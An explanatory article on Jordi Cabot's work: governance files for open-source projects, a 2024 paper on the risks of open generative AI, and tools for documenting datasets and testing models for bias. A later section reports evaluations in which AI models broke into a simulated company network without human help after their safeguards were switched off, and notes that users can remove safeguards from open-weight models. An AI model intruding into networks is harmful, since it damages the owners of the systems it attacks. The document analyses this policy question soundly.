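# Jordi Cabot on open-source governance and the risks of open generative AI

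## Cabot's case for written rules in open-source projects, 2015 to 2023

Jordi Cabot is a researcher who heads the software engineering unit of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST). Since 2015 he has argued that open-source projects should write down who makes their decisions and how, and he has designed small formal languages for doing so. He has since worked on artificial intelligence as well. His group builds tools for describing datasets and for testing language models for bias, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper with 23 others on the open release of generative AI models.

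Cabot received his doctorate from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona in 2006. According to ICREA's profile *Cabot Sagrera, Jordi*, he later led a team of Inria, the French computer science institute, at the École des Mines de Nantes. In May 2015 he became a research professor of ICREA, a Catalan research institution, at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC). He joined LIST in March 2023, according to *Jordi Cabot*, a profile in the Luxembourg business publication Paperjam. He holds a chair there, funded with 3 million euros by FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, to build an open-source platform that generates much of an application's code from models of its data and behaviour. Between 2015 and 2023, he and Javier Cánovas Izquierdo, a colleague at UOC, developed their arguments about project governance together.

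### Basic concepts

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. A project usually keeps its code in a repository, a folder with a record of every change, on a hosting site such as GitHub. An outsider can propose a change by submitting it for review in a pull request. A maintainer, a person with the authority to do so, then accepts or rejects it.

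Project governance is the set of rules that determine who may contribute, what the project accepts, and who decides and by when. The Opensource.com article *What is open source project governance?* refers to "rules or customs", and many projects have only customs. In those projects, someone whose pull request has gone unanswered for two months may be unable to tell whether it has been rejected.

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small formal language made for one kind of task, such as SQL for database queries. Because a DSL has a fixed grammar, a program can read and act on text written in it, which is much harder with ordinary prose.

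AI models do not fit the older idea of open source neatly. A programmer can read the source code that determines what a conventional program does, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which nobody can read as instructions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. People can run and adapt the model with the weights alone, but they cannot tell from them how its developers made it.

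### The argument and the 2015 language

Everybody uses open-source software but few people contribute to it, so a handful of committed people maintain code on which much of society depends. In *For a More Transparent Governance of Open Source*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2023) blame part of the shortage of contributors on missing information about how projects are governed. A developer who cannot find out how decisions are made in a project may expect that learning how it works will take too long, or may fear that hidden power relations will keep her work from counting. The lack of information also hurts users, some of whom choose between similar projects by how healthy and transparent the community looks.

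They propose a single file that is easy to find and read. It should cover at least how to contribute, how the project accepts contributions or ranks features, how long those decisions take, and how a person reaches a position of authority. They call this greater transparency "easy to implement".

Cabot's case for written rules goes back to *Enabling the definition and enforcement of governance rules in open source systems* (2015), in which he and Canovas Izquierdo observed that governance rules are usually implicit or scattered across documentation, forums and issue trackers (the lists where projects record bugs and requests). Many projects by then had a contributing.md file, which explains how to send a pull request but usually not who will judge it or when. They proposed adding a companion file, governance.md, to the project's root folder. Some projects already had one. In *Patterns in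 the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) collected governance files from 710 GitHub repositories and dated the earliest entry to May 2013.

The two researchers added a domain-specific language (DSL) for the contents of the file. A post on the blog Modeling Languages gives two worked examples. A description lists roles, then deadlines, then rules. Each rule has a type that sets how decisions are made: a leader decides alone, people vote by majority, or they vote and need a higher ratio of agreement. The rule's other entries specify which tasks it covers, at what stage it applies (review of a task, review of a patch, or selection for the next release), who may vote, how many votes a decision needs and the deadline.

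Their own project, Collaboro, has only a couple of developers and needs a single rule. The leader decides everything within seven days, and users may make suggestions but cannot vote.

The partial description of the Apache web server is more detailed. People in four roles, from developer to chair of the management committee, may vote if they are available at the time. For a task tagged "code", the required ratio is 1, so everyone who votes must agree, and there must be at least three votes. Any other task needs more than half of the votes, again with a minimum of three votes. If four out of five voters were in favour, a documentation task would go ahead but a change to the code would not. With only two votes, neither could go ahead, even if both votes were in favour.

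Both Apache rules have a deadline of two days. The project's documentation gives no precise length, so the researchers had to supply a number. This shows an advantage of a formal language over a prose guide, because anyone writing a rule in the language has to specify the deadline, which a prose guide can leave out.

Project leaders can fill in a form instead of learning the syntax, and a generator turns each rule into an English sentence for governance.md. For Collaboro, the generated text describes a lone leader who decides "unanimously". A decision engine applies the rules and updates the status of each task in the issue tracker. It is built on Mylyn, an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment that connects to the common trackers. Canovas Izquierdo and Cabot expected the approach to make decisions more transparent, easier to trace and partly automatic. Ten years later, Cabot and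 other colleagues proposed a new language that also covers AI agents.

### Why foundations do not fill the gap

A project might hope to get ready-made rules by joining a software foundation, a non-profit that provides legal cover, sponsorship and infrastructure. In *A Survey of Software Foundations in Open Source*, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2020) examined 101 foundations. Fifty-seven supported the development of particular software, and most of the others promoted free software in general. Forty-five gave no information on at least one of their mission, organisation, projects or bylaws.

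The researchers then studied 27 foundations in depth, choosing those that supported specific software and were international, independent and transparent. They found that 19 had a code of conduct and about half had a technical board. Governance was perhaps the most neglected subject. Most relied on issue trackers to identify work, but it was often unclear who ranked or approved the tasks, and by what procedure.

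Foundations' practices varied widely. Apache and Mozilla described their decision processes clearly. The Open Source Geospatial Foundation said it had no interest in controlling its projects, while the .NET Foundation required its projects to follow a governance process adopted by its board. Overall, the study found that foundations have limited influence on day-to-day governance, so projects still need rules of their own. This finding is more convincing because the 27 cases had already passed a test of transparency, and even their rules were hard to find.

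### Three counts of written governance

The pair ran three analyses for the 2023 article, each covering fewer projects in more depth than the last. They call all three preliminary.

The first was a search of more than 200 million GitHub repositories for the word "governance" in the readme, the file visitors see first. It found 21,114 repositories, about 0.01%. The percentage is so low partly because the total includes every repository on the site, even those of people who work alone and have nobody to govern.

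The second analysis covered 13,937 repositories, dating from 2017 onwards, from four families of packages and plug-ins. None had a governance.md file. The researchers also looked for contributing and code-of-conduct files, since these can contain governance rules.

| Ecosystem | Repositories | Governance file | Contributing file | Code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPM (JavaScript) | 4,636 | 0% | 6.23% | 4.36% |
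| R (statistics) | 1,826 | 0% | 16.10% | 15.12% |
| Laravel (PHP) | 1,447 | 0% | 23.43% | 5.46% |
| WordPress plug-ins | 6,028 | 0% | 4.05% | 2.17% |

Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot admit that both searches have weaknesses. A program that looks for a word or a file name will miss rules kept elsewhere and count pages that use "governance" in another sense or contain almost nothing about how the project is governed.

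For the third analysis, they selected the 25 software projects with the most stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark) on 13 May 2022. They read each project's readme, guidelines and metadata and followed the links. Fifteen projects (60%) gave no governance information. Eight (32%) covered two or three of the four matters on the researchers' list, and two (8%), React and Kubernetes, covered all four. Only Node had a governance.md file. The most common omission was how long a contributor should expect to wait for an answer, which is probably what a newcomer would most like to know.

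Twenty-five famous projects are a small and unusual sample, and the trend across counts is hard to read. In 2016, Cánovas Izquierdo found that one of the top 25, Docker, described its governance and seven more gave partial information. Writing alone in *Projects that make their rules explicit would see more participation* (2018), he found five that described their governance and one that gave limited information. In the 2023 count, two gave a full account and eight gave partial information. The projects in the top 25 changed between the first two counts, and the criteria may have differed across all three. The 2018 article describes a clear improvement, while the 2023 article reports no significant one. Cabot and colleagues repeated the count in 2025.

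A larger independent sample supports the main point. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) collected 8,000 highly starred repositories, 1,000 for each of eight licences, and searched every folder for a file with "governance" in its name. They found such files in 72 repositories (0.9%), and only 54 of those had any content. Projects under the Apache licence accounted for 40 of the 72. Like the automated searches of 2023, this search misses rules kept under another name, but it shows that dedicated governance files are rare even among popular projects.

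Oliveira and colleagues also found that projects are not easy to compare using their existing files. A title such as "maintainer" carries different duties in different projects, and nearly identical jobs have different titles. This is a fair argument for the more precise definitions Cabot wants, though two projects could share a grammar and still define "maintainer" differently.

### Which governance model they prefer

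Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot think projects differ too much for any one governance model to be ideal. They concede that even a "benevolent dictator for life", a founder with the last word on everything, seems to work in some cases. But they would prefer one-person rule to be the exception and limited to a project's beginning, because otherwise there is a high risk of a fork, in which part of the community copies the code and starts a rival project. They point to Python, which moved to a steering council after its creator, Guido van Rossum, stepped down.

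Producing OSS's *Consensus-based Democracy*, part of a guide to running open-source projects, describes the same drift. When a founder steps down or tries to share power, the group has a chance to settle on a collective system, and once it has, it is unlikely to go back. That explains why older projects tend to have group rule, but it does not show that group rule made them last.

The pair found that some projects react badly to the word "democratic" because they assume it means one equal vote for everybody. A democratic project could also weight each person's votes by the value of their contributions. The article does not specify who would assess that value, which could matter as much as the voting rule. If the existing maintainers do the assessing, weighted votes may leave power with them.

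They also want people who do not write code to have a say. Ordinary users need not have an opinion on the software's architecture, but the rules should guarantee them a hearing on the parts of the project that concern them. A project with outside funding should decide whether its funders have a right to influence it.

They suggest that projects copy good examples such as Node, Drupal and Debian, agree on one place for the rules, and start from templates for common governance models. Foundations could require projects to have a governance file before joining. If projects wrote their rules in a domain-specific language, developers could search for projects that commit to handling pull requests quickly.

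### Whether written rules raise participation

The title of Cánovas Izquierdo's 2018 article includes the prediction that explicit rules would bring more participation, but the article counts documents and does not compare participation in projects with and without them. The 2023 article gives reasons why missing rules should deter people, but does not measure how many people they deter. The causation could also run the other way, if projects that are already doing well attract enough people to need rules.

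Some older evidence supports Cabot's case. In *The Governance and Control of Open Source Software Projects*, Di Tullio and Staples (2013) sorted volunteer projects into three types. The type they call the "Defined Community" had the strongest coordination and the best project climate, and it also used control mechanisms most extensively. This is an association, and it doesn't show whether the controls came before the better coordination and climate or after them.

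The best data on timing concern contributing files, which are related to governance files. In *The Introduction of README and CONTRIBUTING Files in Open Source Software Development*, Gaughan, Champion and colleagues (2025) traced 714 projects from the Debian Linux distribution that had a contributing file. The median project published it 1,806 days, or nearly five years, after its first commit (a saved change to the code). In a typical project, activity grew by about 3.9 commits a week over the three weeks before the file appeared, rose again in the week of publication, and then fell by about 3.5 commits a week. The file may not have caused the fall, since a project may publish its guidelines just before a release, when work would slow anyway. But the growth came before the file, and Gaughan and colleagues found no evidence that the files cause growth. This counts against Cabot's prediction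 only by analogy, because a contributing file is not a governance file, but the analogy is fairly close, as advocates of contributing files make the same promise about newcomers.

Rules also seem to accumulate as a project moves from founder rule to community rule. Noori and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 repositories making this move. Among the files with enough text to compare, the average number of types of role rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the number of types of action from 3.86 to 4.46. About half of the increase in roles and more than a third of the increase in actions remained after the researchers corrected for later versions being longer. Founders' formal positions remained, and communities added committees and oversight around them. In more than half of the repositories, though, all the recorded revisions fell on a single day, which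 suggests that many projects write their rules once and leave them alone. The researchers studied only the texts, so they cannot say whether anyone followed the rules or whether more people joined.

Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) did look at behaviour in *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, analysing the mailing lists of 208 projects in the Apache Incubator, which prepares projects for membership of the Apache Software Foundation and either "graduates" or retires them. The more rules Apache had on a topic, the more closely the projects' routine activity on that topic resembled the rules (a correlation of 0.74). Yet following the rules on the most heavily regulated topics did not predict graduation. Voting was a partial exception. Projects whose practice matched Apache's voting procedure were more likely to graduate, even when the researchers excluded rules that apply only at the end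 of incubation. Formal duties could also harm a project. Apache Gossip, which was small, struggled with the foundation's regular reporting and eventually retired. Because all 208 projects had the same written rules, the researchers could compare only how closely projects followed them, not how projects would have fared without rules.

The most encouraging case for Cabot is data.table, a widely used R package that had depended on a single maintainer. Its community began discussing a governance document in August 2023 and adopted it that December. The document defined roles, set public criteria for promotion and established a voting procedure. Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues compared roughly a year before the change with a year after it in *Governance Matters* (2026). Recruitment of new contributors rose by 200%, retention tripled, and the average time to close a pull request fell from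 over 700 days to under a week.

These effects are large, but they cannot all be credited to the document. In the same period, the community also began translation work, mentoring, and outreach funded by the US National Science Foundation, any of which could have brought in newcomers. Part of the fall in closing times may result from how they were measured, because the study period ended in January 2025, before a pull request opened in 2024 could have waited 700 days. The accompanying survey has 17 usable responses, eight of them from people with less than a year's experience, who had probably never worked under the old arrangement. Two of the paper's five authors belong to the project.

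Events at data.table followed the same order as in the Debian sample. Contributions outgrew what one reviewer could handle, and the community wrote its rules in response. The rules quite possibly then helped newcomers stay, which would be a more modest benefit than Cánovas Izquierdo predicted in 2018. Establishing even that would require comparing projects under similar strain that were otherwise alike, only some of which had adopted a governance file.

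## The 2024 paper on the risks and opportunities of open generative AI

Cabot's work on project governance deals with software that is already open. In 2024 he joined a dispute over whether developers should openly release generative AI models, which produce text, images and other content. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that developers should be free to do so, and that others should encourage them, as long as they do it responsibly.

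Cabot is one of 24 authors on the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper does not show who wrote what and includes a disclaimer that the authors do not all agree with every view in it, so nobody can safely attribute a particular position to Cabot alone. A slightly different group of 25, again including Cabot, published a longer companion report, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024).

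The work began at a workshop that Meta organised, and Meta also gave travel grants. The company releases its Llama models with downloadable weights, so it had an interest in the conclusion. According to the ICML paper, Meta had no editorial input.

### The three stages

The argument covers only part of AI's expected development, which Eiras and colleagues divide into undated stages based on adoption and capability. In the near-term stage, people experiment with existing techniques. In the mid-term stage, use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same techniques. Benefits and risks grow predictably, but capabilities do not change radically. The group expected more AI agents at this stage, meaning language-model programs that carry out tasks by taking actions. The long-term stage begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

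The ICML paper recommends open release only in the near-term and mid-term stages. It gives no measurable threshold for the start of the long-term stage, so people can disagree about whether the recommendation still applies.

### The openness scale

A developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others, so Eiras and colleagues grade twelve parts separately. They grade the six code parts from C1 (unreleased) to C5 (free of restrictions) and the six data parts, which include the model's weights, from D1 to D5.

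For a part that is public, the grade depends on its licence. A licence earns one point for each of five permissions:

- using the part for research
- using it commercially
- modifying it as one wishes
- holding copyright in the modified version
- publishing the modified version under a different licence

Five points give C5 for code or D5 for data, four give C4 or D4, and two or three give C3 or D3. With one point or none, code gets C2 but data still gets D3, because D2 is for data and weights available only through a paid online service.

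Meta's licence for Llama 2 earns three points: one for allowing research use, one for allowing commercial use, and one for letting people hold copyright in what they derive from the model. It earns none for free modification or relicensing. Llama 2's weights are therefore rated D3, and the code for running it is rated C3. The training code is rated C1 and the training data D1 because Meta released neither.

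The Llama 2 example also shows some weaknesses in the scale. The licence gets the full point for commercial use although, as the companion report notes, it permits that use only for products with up to 700 million monthly users. D3 is also a broad grade. The weights of OPT, an earlier Meta model, receive it too, although their licence allows only research.

The group graded 40 language models released from 2019 to 2023, most of them chosen for their ratings in Chatbot Arena (where people compare models' answers), academic citations or downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The models were split fairly evenly between open and closed, both for their weights and for the code to run them. In the paper's table, more than half of the models have downloadable weights, and the weights of 11 are unavailable in any form.

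Training data and safety tests were mostly closed. Eight of the nine models graded on the data developers used to fit them to human preferences are D1. All five models graded on automatic safety-testing code are C1. Few models have these grades because the paper marks most models "not applicable" on both parts.

### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has a pass-or-fail test for AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must share the weights, the training code, the code that prepared the data, and all the training data that it can legally share. Where the law forbids sharing, as it may with medical records, a detailed description of the data is enough. Volunteers who tried out the test passed Pythia and T5, among others, and failed Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2.

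Governments have since preferred a graded approach. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary, which it had helped to draft, with four tiers. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the weights, all the code and the full training data under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" allows exceptions for data that developers legally or technically cannot share. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code needed to run the model, under an open-source licence. "Weights Available AI" covers the same two parts under a licence that restricts their use.

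The table below applies the three approaches to models from the 2024 paper. The ministers did not grade any models, so the last column is based on each model's licence and published parts.

| Model | Grades on the 2024 scale | Open Source AI Definition | 2026 tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training code C5, training data D5, weights D5 | Passes | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| Mistral-7B | Training code C1, training data D1, weights D5 | Not on the published list | Open Weights AI |
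| BLOOM | Training code C5, training data unclear, weights D4 | Would probably pass with a different licence | Weights Available AI |
| Llama 2 | Training code C1, training data D1, weights D3 | Fails | Weights Available AI |

A single label can hide differences between models. BLOOM's developers published the training code, which Mistral did not, yet BLOOM falls into a lower tier because its licence prohibits certain uses. The 2024 scale records both facts, but none of its five questions covers prohibited uses, so BLOOM's licence still gets four points. However, the scale's twelve grades are hard to use in a law or a purchasing rule.

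Few current models would meet the stricter standards. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) examined 40 models with available weights and found that half were Open Weights AI, half were Weights Available AI, and none reached the two upper tiers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. Eiras and colleagues appealed to developers to correct the imbalance they found in 2023, but it has persisted.

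None of these schemes measures safety. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as a separate discussion, so a fully open model can be dangerous or harmless.

### The claimed benefits and the two conceded risks

The best-supported benefits in the ICML paper concern research and control. Researchers can examine an open model's internals and repeat one another's experiments, which a paid online service often prevents. A company that builds a product on an open model can keep the version it has, adapt it and run it on its own machines, whereas the supplier of a closed model may change or withdraw the model without warning. Speakers of less common languages can adapt an open model that its developer didn't design for them.

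The group qualifies several of its other claims. Open models are free to download but expensive to run, and large organisations are better placed to save money with them than small ones. Greater transparency may not increase public trust if only experts can understand what developers publish. Open models spread access to AI, but the group calls them "currently undemocratic" in the sense that mostly for-profit companies still make the basic decisions about them.

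Later economic evidence is favourable but limited. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* summarises a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper found that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at much lower cost, and that across 33 countries, more open-source AI activity went with faster economic growth. This correlation may arise because richer or faster-growing countries have more programmers.

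Eiras and colleagues concede two risks of open models. People can retrain a model to produce harmful content despite its developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. The developer cannot fix faults in copies people already have or cut off a user, and changing the licence will not stop anyone who means harm. The group asks developers and hosting sites to follow responsible release policies, which can prevent a bad release.

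The benefits and risks depend on different parts of a model. Unless it states otherwise, the paper uses "open source" to mean that all of these parts are public. Several benefits, such as settling copyright disputes or checking what a model learned from, require the training data, while the two risks the paper concedes require only the weights. The usual release in 2026 includes the weights but little or no training data, so it carries all of the risk the paper describes but only some of the benefit.

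### Four claims made for closed models

The group answers four arguments for closed models. The first is that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. The group accepts that several studies found closed models safer, but replies that closed models' safeguards also fail and that the gap should narrow. This reply shows that closed models are imperfect, but not that open models are as safe. A closed model's provider can fix a failed safeguard for everyone, while a user with a copy of a model's weights can permanently remove even a safeguard that was good at release.

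The second claim, that developers can always restrict access to a closed model, is wrong. As the group notes, an early customer leaked a model belonging to the French company Mistral. Closed models can also be stolen, or run on a customer's own machines, where the developer cannot reach them. But better security makes leaks less likely, whereas a developer who releases a model openly is certain to give up control.

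The group disputes the claim that governments can make closed developers safer through regulation, pointing out that some companies have released closed models with poor safeguards and that criminals can build and sell their own. The same is true of most regulated products. These points show that regulation will miss some cases, but they don't establish how much harm it would prevent.

The last claim is that the model's provider must deal with every safety problem. The group replies that harm depends on who uses a model and what other resources they have. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon still needs chemicals and equipment, and police forces, internet companies and others also protect the public. This is the most persuasive of the four answers, but it is weaker for attacks on computer networks, which need no controlled materials.

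Except for the one about regulation, the claims use absolute terms ("inherently", "always", "all"), which makes them easier to refute. A more careful opponent would say only that closed models are usually easier to control, and the group's answers do little to rebut that.

### Recommendations, and the case for separate rules

The ICML paper has five recommendations for developers:

- publish training and evaluation data, with records of where it came from
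- build better open tests, including safety tests, and run them before release
- carry out security audits at several levels, especially for critical uses such as mental health
- compare each open model with its closest closed competitor
- study the wider effects on society

Cabot's group had already built tools related to the first two, DescribeML for describing datasets and LangBiTe for testing models for bias.

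Eiras and colleagues insist that opening a model should be "voluntary rather than imposed". They fear that companies would stop investing in models, which are expensive to train, if a law forced them to give the results away. In the companion report, they also oppose restricting open development and want governments to regulate the improper use of models instead. Developers would not be liable for what others did with their models unless they had encouraged the misuse or had reason to believe that the data or the model was illegal.

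The European think tank CFG disagrees about development. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that governments cannot simply apply open-source software policies to open-weight models. Public review usually makes open software more secure, and a project can correct its mistakes in the next version. But users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and thousands of such altered models are already circulating.

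CFG also gives an example of voluntary practice. OpenAI delayed an open-weight release for extra safety testing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released comparable models without presenting equivalent tests. Under a voluntary system, the least careful developer capable of building a model decides whether it becomes available, which is a serious problem for the ICML paper's position.

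CFG proposes replacing voluntary practice with tiers of release. Developers of less capable models would face few restrictions, while those with more advanced models would have to present stronger evidence of safety. Some powerful models might go only to approved researchers. CFG values open models and wants European governments to buy them where they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. But European release standards would not stop Chinese companies, which lead in open-weight models, from publishing elsewhere. CFG partly accepts this difficulty, which is why it also asks for stronger defences against models that Europe does not control.

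### Whether the paper's premise still holds

The ICML paper mentioned catastrophic risks, such as chemical warfare, but set them aside because models at the time had limited capabilities. Safety in the first two stages therefore mainly meant preventing models from producing toxic content, giving dangerous advice or following malicious instructions. On computer security, the companion report said that open models added little risk, that AI was poor at inventing new kinds of attack, and that there was no evidence it could discover previously unknown security flaws.

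This is out of date on computer security. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network that this UK government body has built. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April 2026.

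Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards.

Both models are closed, so the results do not show that any open-weight model can do the same. But the last of those cautions applies much less to open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards that the public normally meets when using a closed model. The institute's test conditions are therefore a reasonable guide to what an equally capable open-weight model could do.

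The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore matters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the leading open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

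If that gap stays the same, open-weight models will match the Astra models around the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough because the delay in average test scores may not apply to breaking into a whole network, and developers could withhold a model with such abilities.

The ICML paper correctly predicted that open models would catch up in performance, but that weakens its safety argument. The companion report had suggested that attackers would lose interest in old open models as better closed models appeared, which are monitored more closely. As the performance gap narrows, attackers have less reason to switch. There is also less time to repair vulnerable systems after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability and before an open one does.

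Deciding which stage AI has reached does not fix the problem with the paper's premise. If late 2026 still belongs to the mid-term stage because developers have mostly scaled up existing techniques, mid-term models can do far more harm than the paper assumed. If the long-term stage has begun, the paper's recommendation no longer covers the newest models. The group anticipated something like this and called in its impact statement for a new assessment if unpredictable changes violate the paper's assumptions.

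Much of the paper's case for open release still holds for less capable models, which add little to what people can already do. For models near the frontier, the evidence now favours testing for dangerous abilities before release and giving someone other than the developer the power to block it. That goes further than the paper's voluntary recommendations. The evidence on hacking does not settle the question for biological weapons, where the companion report relied mainly on how hard it is to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

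### The companion report on the long-term stage

In the companion report, the group extends the case for openness to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. The group calls any discussion of AGI's risks "highly speculative". Its argument depends on technical alignment, by which it means that an AI system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

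If AGI arrives before anyone has achieved technical alignment, the group thinks the distinction between open and closed would start to break down, because nobody could contain an uncontrollable system. Before then, openness could help by letting more researchers work on alignment and revealing failures early. But it would also let more people build powerful systems, and the report does not show that work on alignment would grow faster than work on capabilities.

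If technical alignment instead succeeds, a closed AGI would serve whoever owned it, and the group fears that one company or government would gain unprecedented power. Regulators could use an open AGI to check companies, and consumers could use it to protect their interests. The group also hopes that open AGI would help societies find better ways to cooperate and settle conflicts.

The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and restricting open models could concentrate power further. But the proposed balance of power requires that defenders can keep up with attackers and that ordinary groups can afford the computers to run an AGI. It also requires tolerating people who would use their copy to do harm. The paper describes it as a benefit that different actors could align open systems with their own interests, but those actors would include criminals and hostile governments.

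## Tools for documenting datasets and testing models for bias, 2022 to 2025

Cabot and colleagues then at UOC built two tools related to the 2024 paper's recommendations. He developed DescribeML, for describing datasets, with Joan Giner-Miguelez and Abel Gómez, and LangBiTe, for testing language models for bias, with Sergio Morales and Robert Clarisó.

### DescribeML and Croissant

Many of a model's faults come from its data. A model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital can fail at another because of how the first hospital took its images. Researchers had therefore proposed lists of questions for dataset creators to answer, but the answers were in ordinary prose. In *A domain-specific language for describing machine learning datasets*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2022) turned the questions into a DSL.

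A description covers the dataset's files and what each field contains. It also records who collected and labelled the data, what equipment they used, and how they checked the labels. A section on social concerns deals with bias, privacy and content that may offend particular groups. The creators also state what the data are for.

People documenting a set of chest X-rays might list the image files and labels, name the hospital and the scanner, and record that two radiologists labelled each image and how often they agreed. Under social concerns, they might warn that few of the patients were women. A developer at another hospital could then see why a model trained on these images might not work there.

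DescribeML is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to Modeling Languages' *Data is the new code*, it completes entries automatically, checks them and links related ones. It can check only the form of the entries, so a creator who does not know who labelled the data can still write something vague.

Croissant, a format promoted by the MLCommons consortium, has a similar purpose. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary for web pages that search engines can read, and its "Responsible AI" extension covers many of the same points as DescribeML. The main difference is that creators have to install DescribeML, whereas the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing open models, has Croissant built in, as Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot note in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*.

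Giner-Miguelez later co-wrote the 2024 paper on Croissant and, with Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, *Croissant Baker* (2026), which covers generating Croissant metadata. The ideas behind DescribeML may therefore have had more influence through the shared Croissant format than through the group's own tool.

### What dataset creators write down

Most existing datasets have no structured description, but scientists often publish a "data paper" about theirs. In *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024), Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot tested whether language models could extract the facts needed for such a description from these papers. They chose 12 papers, six each from the journals Scientific Data and Data in Brief, and first described every dataset by hand. For each question about a dataset, their program found the most relevant passages in the paper and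 told a model to answer from them alone. Further prompts refined the answer or sorted it into a category.

GPT-3.5 was right 81.21% of the time and Flan-UL2 69.13%, though both models are long out of date. GPT-3.5 named the authors and funders correctly for all 12 datasets but got the licence right for only one. Data papers usually state the licence of the paper itself, and the models gave that as the dataset's licence. This error is serious because the licence determines what a developer may do with the data. Where a paper was unclear about where and when the data was collected, the models tended to give the authors' institution and the publication date. Almost all the false answers repeated something that was in the paper, so a reader checking quickly could miss them.

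The overall scores also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers counted "not stated" as correct when the information was missing. GPT-3.5 was right every time about plans for withdrawing a dataset, probably because most of the papers included no such plans.

The group then applied the method to 4,041 papers published in the same two journals between 2015 and mid-2023. The program only had to detect whether a paper contained the information, which is easier than extracting it correctly. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) reports that more than 96% of the papers described the recommended uses, the collection process and the sources, but other points were much rarer. For comparison, the researchers also analysed 232 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

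| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns (datasets about people) | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Plans for maintaining the data | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Profile of the people the data describe (datasets about people) | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Profile of the people who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Profile of the people who labelled the data (labelled datasets) | 3.6% | 2.2% |

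The researchers' explanation is that authors write down what journals and conferences ask for in their submission guidelines. The journals ask about uses and sources, while NeurIPS encourages authors to follow the documentation lists that inspired DescribeML, and 91% of its papers had such an attachment. Machine-learning researchers may also have more reason to think about how a model will use their data. Guidelines do not always work, because hardly any authors answer the questions on those lists about who collected and labelled the data.

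The researchers checked about 1% of the papers by hand. The program was right about limits and social concerns in 94.59% of cases, but about label checking in only 72.22%. In one mistake, it treated counting organisms under a microscope as labelling data. An error rate of 5% is large compared with a finding of 8%, so the true share of journal papers that state limits could be several percentage points higher or lower. An error of that size could not explain the gap between the journals and NeurIPS. The figures also show only whether a paper mentioned a topic, so a single vague sentence counted as much as a full account.

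The share of papers in the journals that reported limits rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022. But better documentation of published datasets would not show what data most open-weight models were trained on, because their developers rarely release it.

### How LangBiTe works

People can test a model without seeing its training data. In *Automating Bias Testing of LLMs* (2023), Morales, Clarisó and Cabot defined a bias test as a prompt and a check on the reply. They developed the idea into a full language in *A DSL for Testing LLMs for Fairness and Bias* (2024).

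A user first chooses ethical concerns, such as racism, and the communities that a model might treat unfairly. According to Modeling Languages, one person sets these requirements, and a tester then selects the models, the number of tests and settings such as the randomness of the replies.

LangBiTe takes its prompts from libraries in English, Spanish and Catalan, each with more than 300 prompts and templates on ageism, sexism, racism, xenophobia, religion, politics and prejudice against LGBTQIA+ people. One template has gaps for two sexual orientations, followed by "people should have the same civil rights".

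A template with p gaps and n communities to choose from gives up to n! / (p!(n − p)!) prompts. If the user lists gay, bisexual and heterosexual people, a template with two gaps gives up to 3! / (2! × 1!) = 3 prompts, one for each pair of orientations. With ten communities, it would give up to 45.

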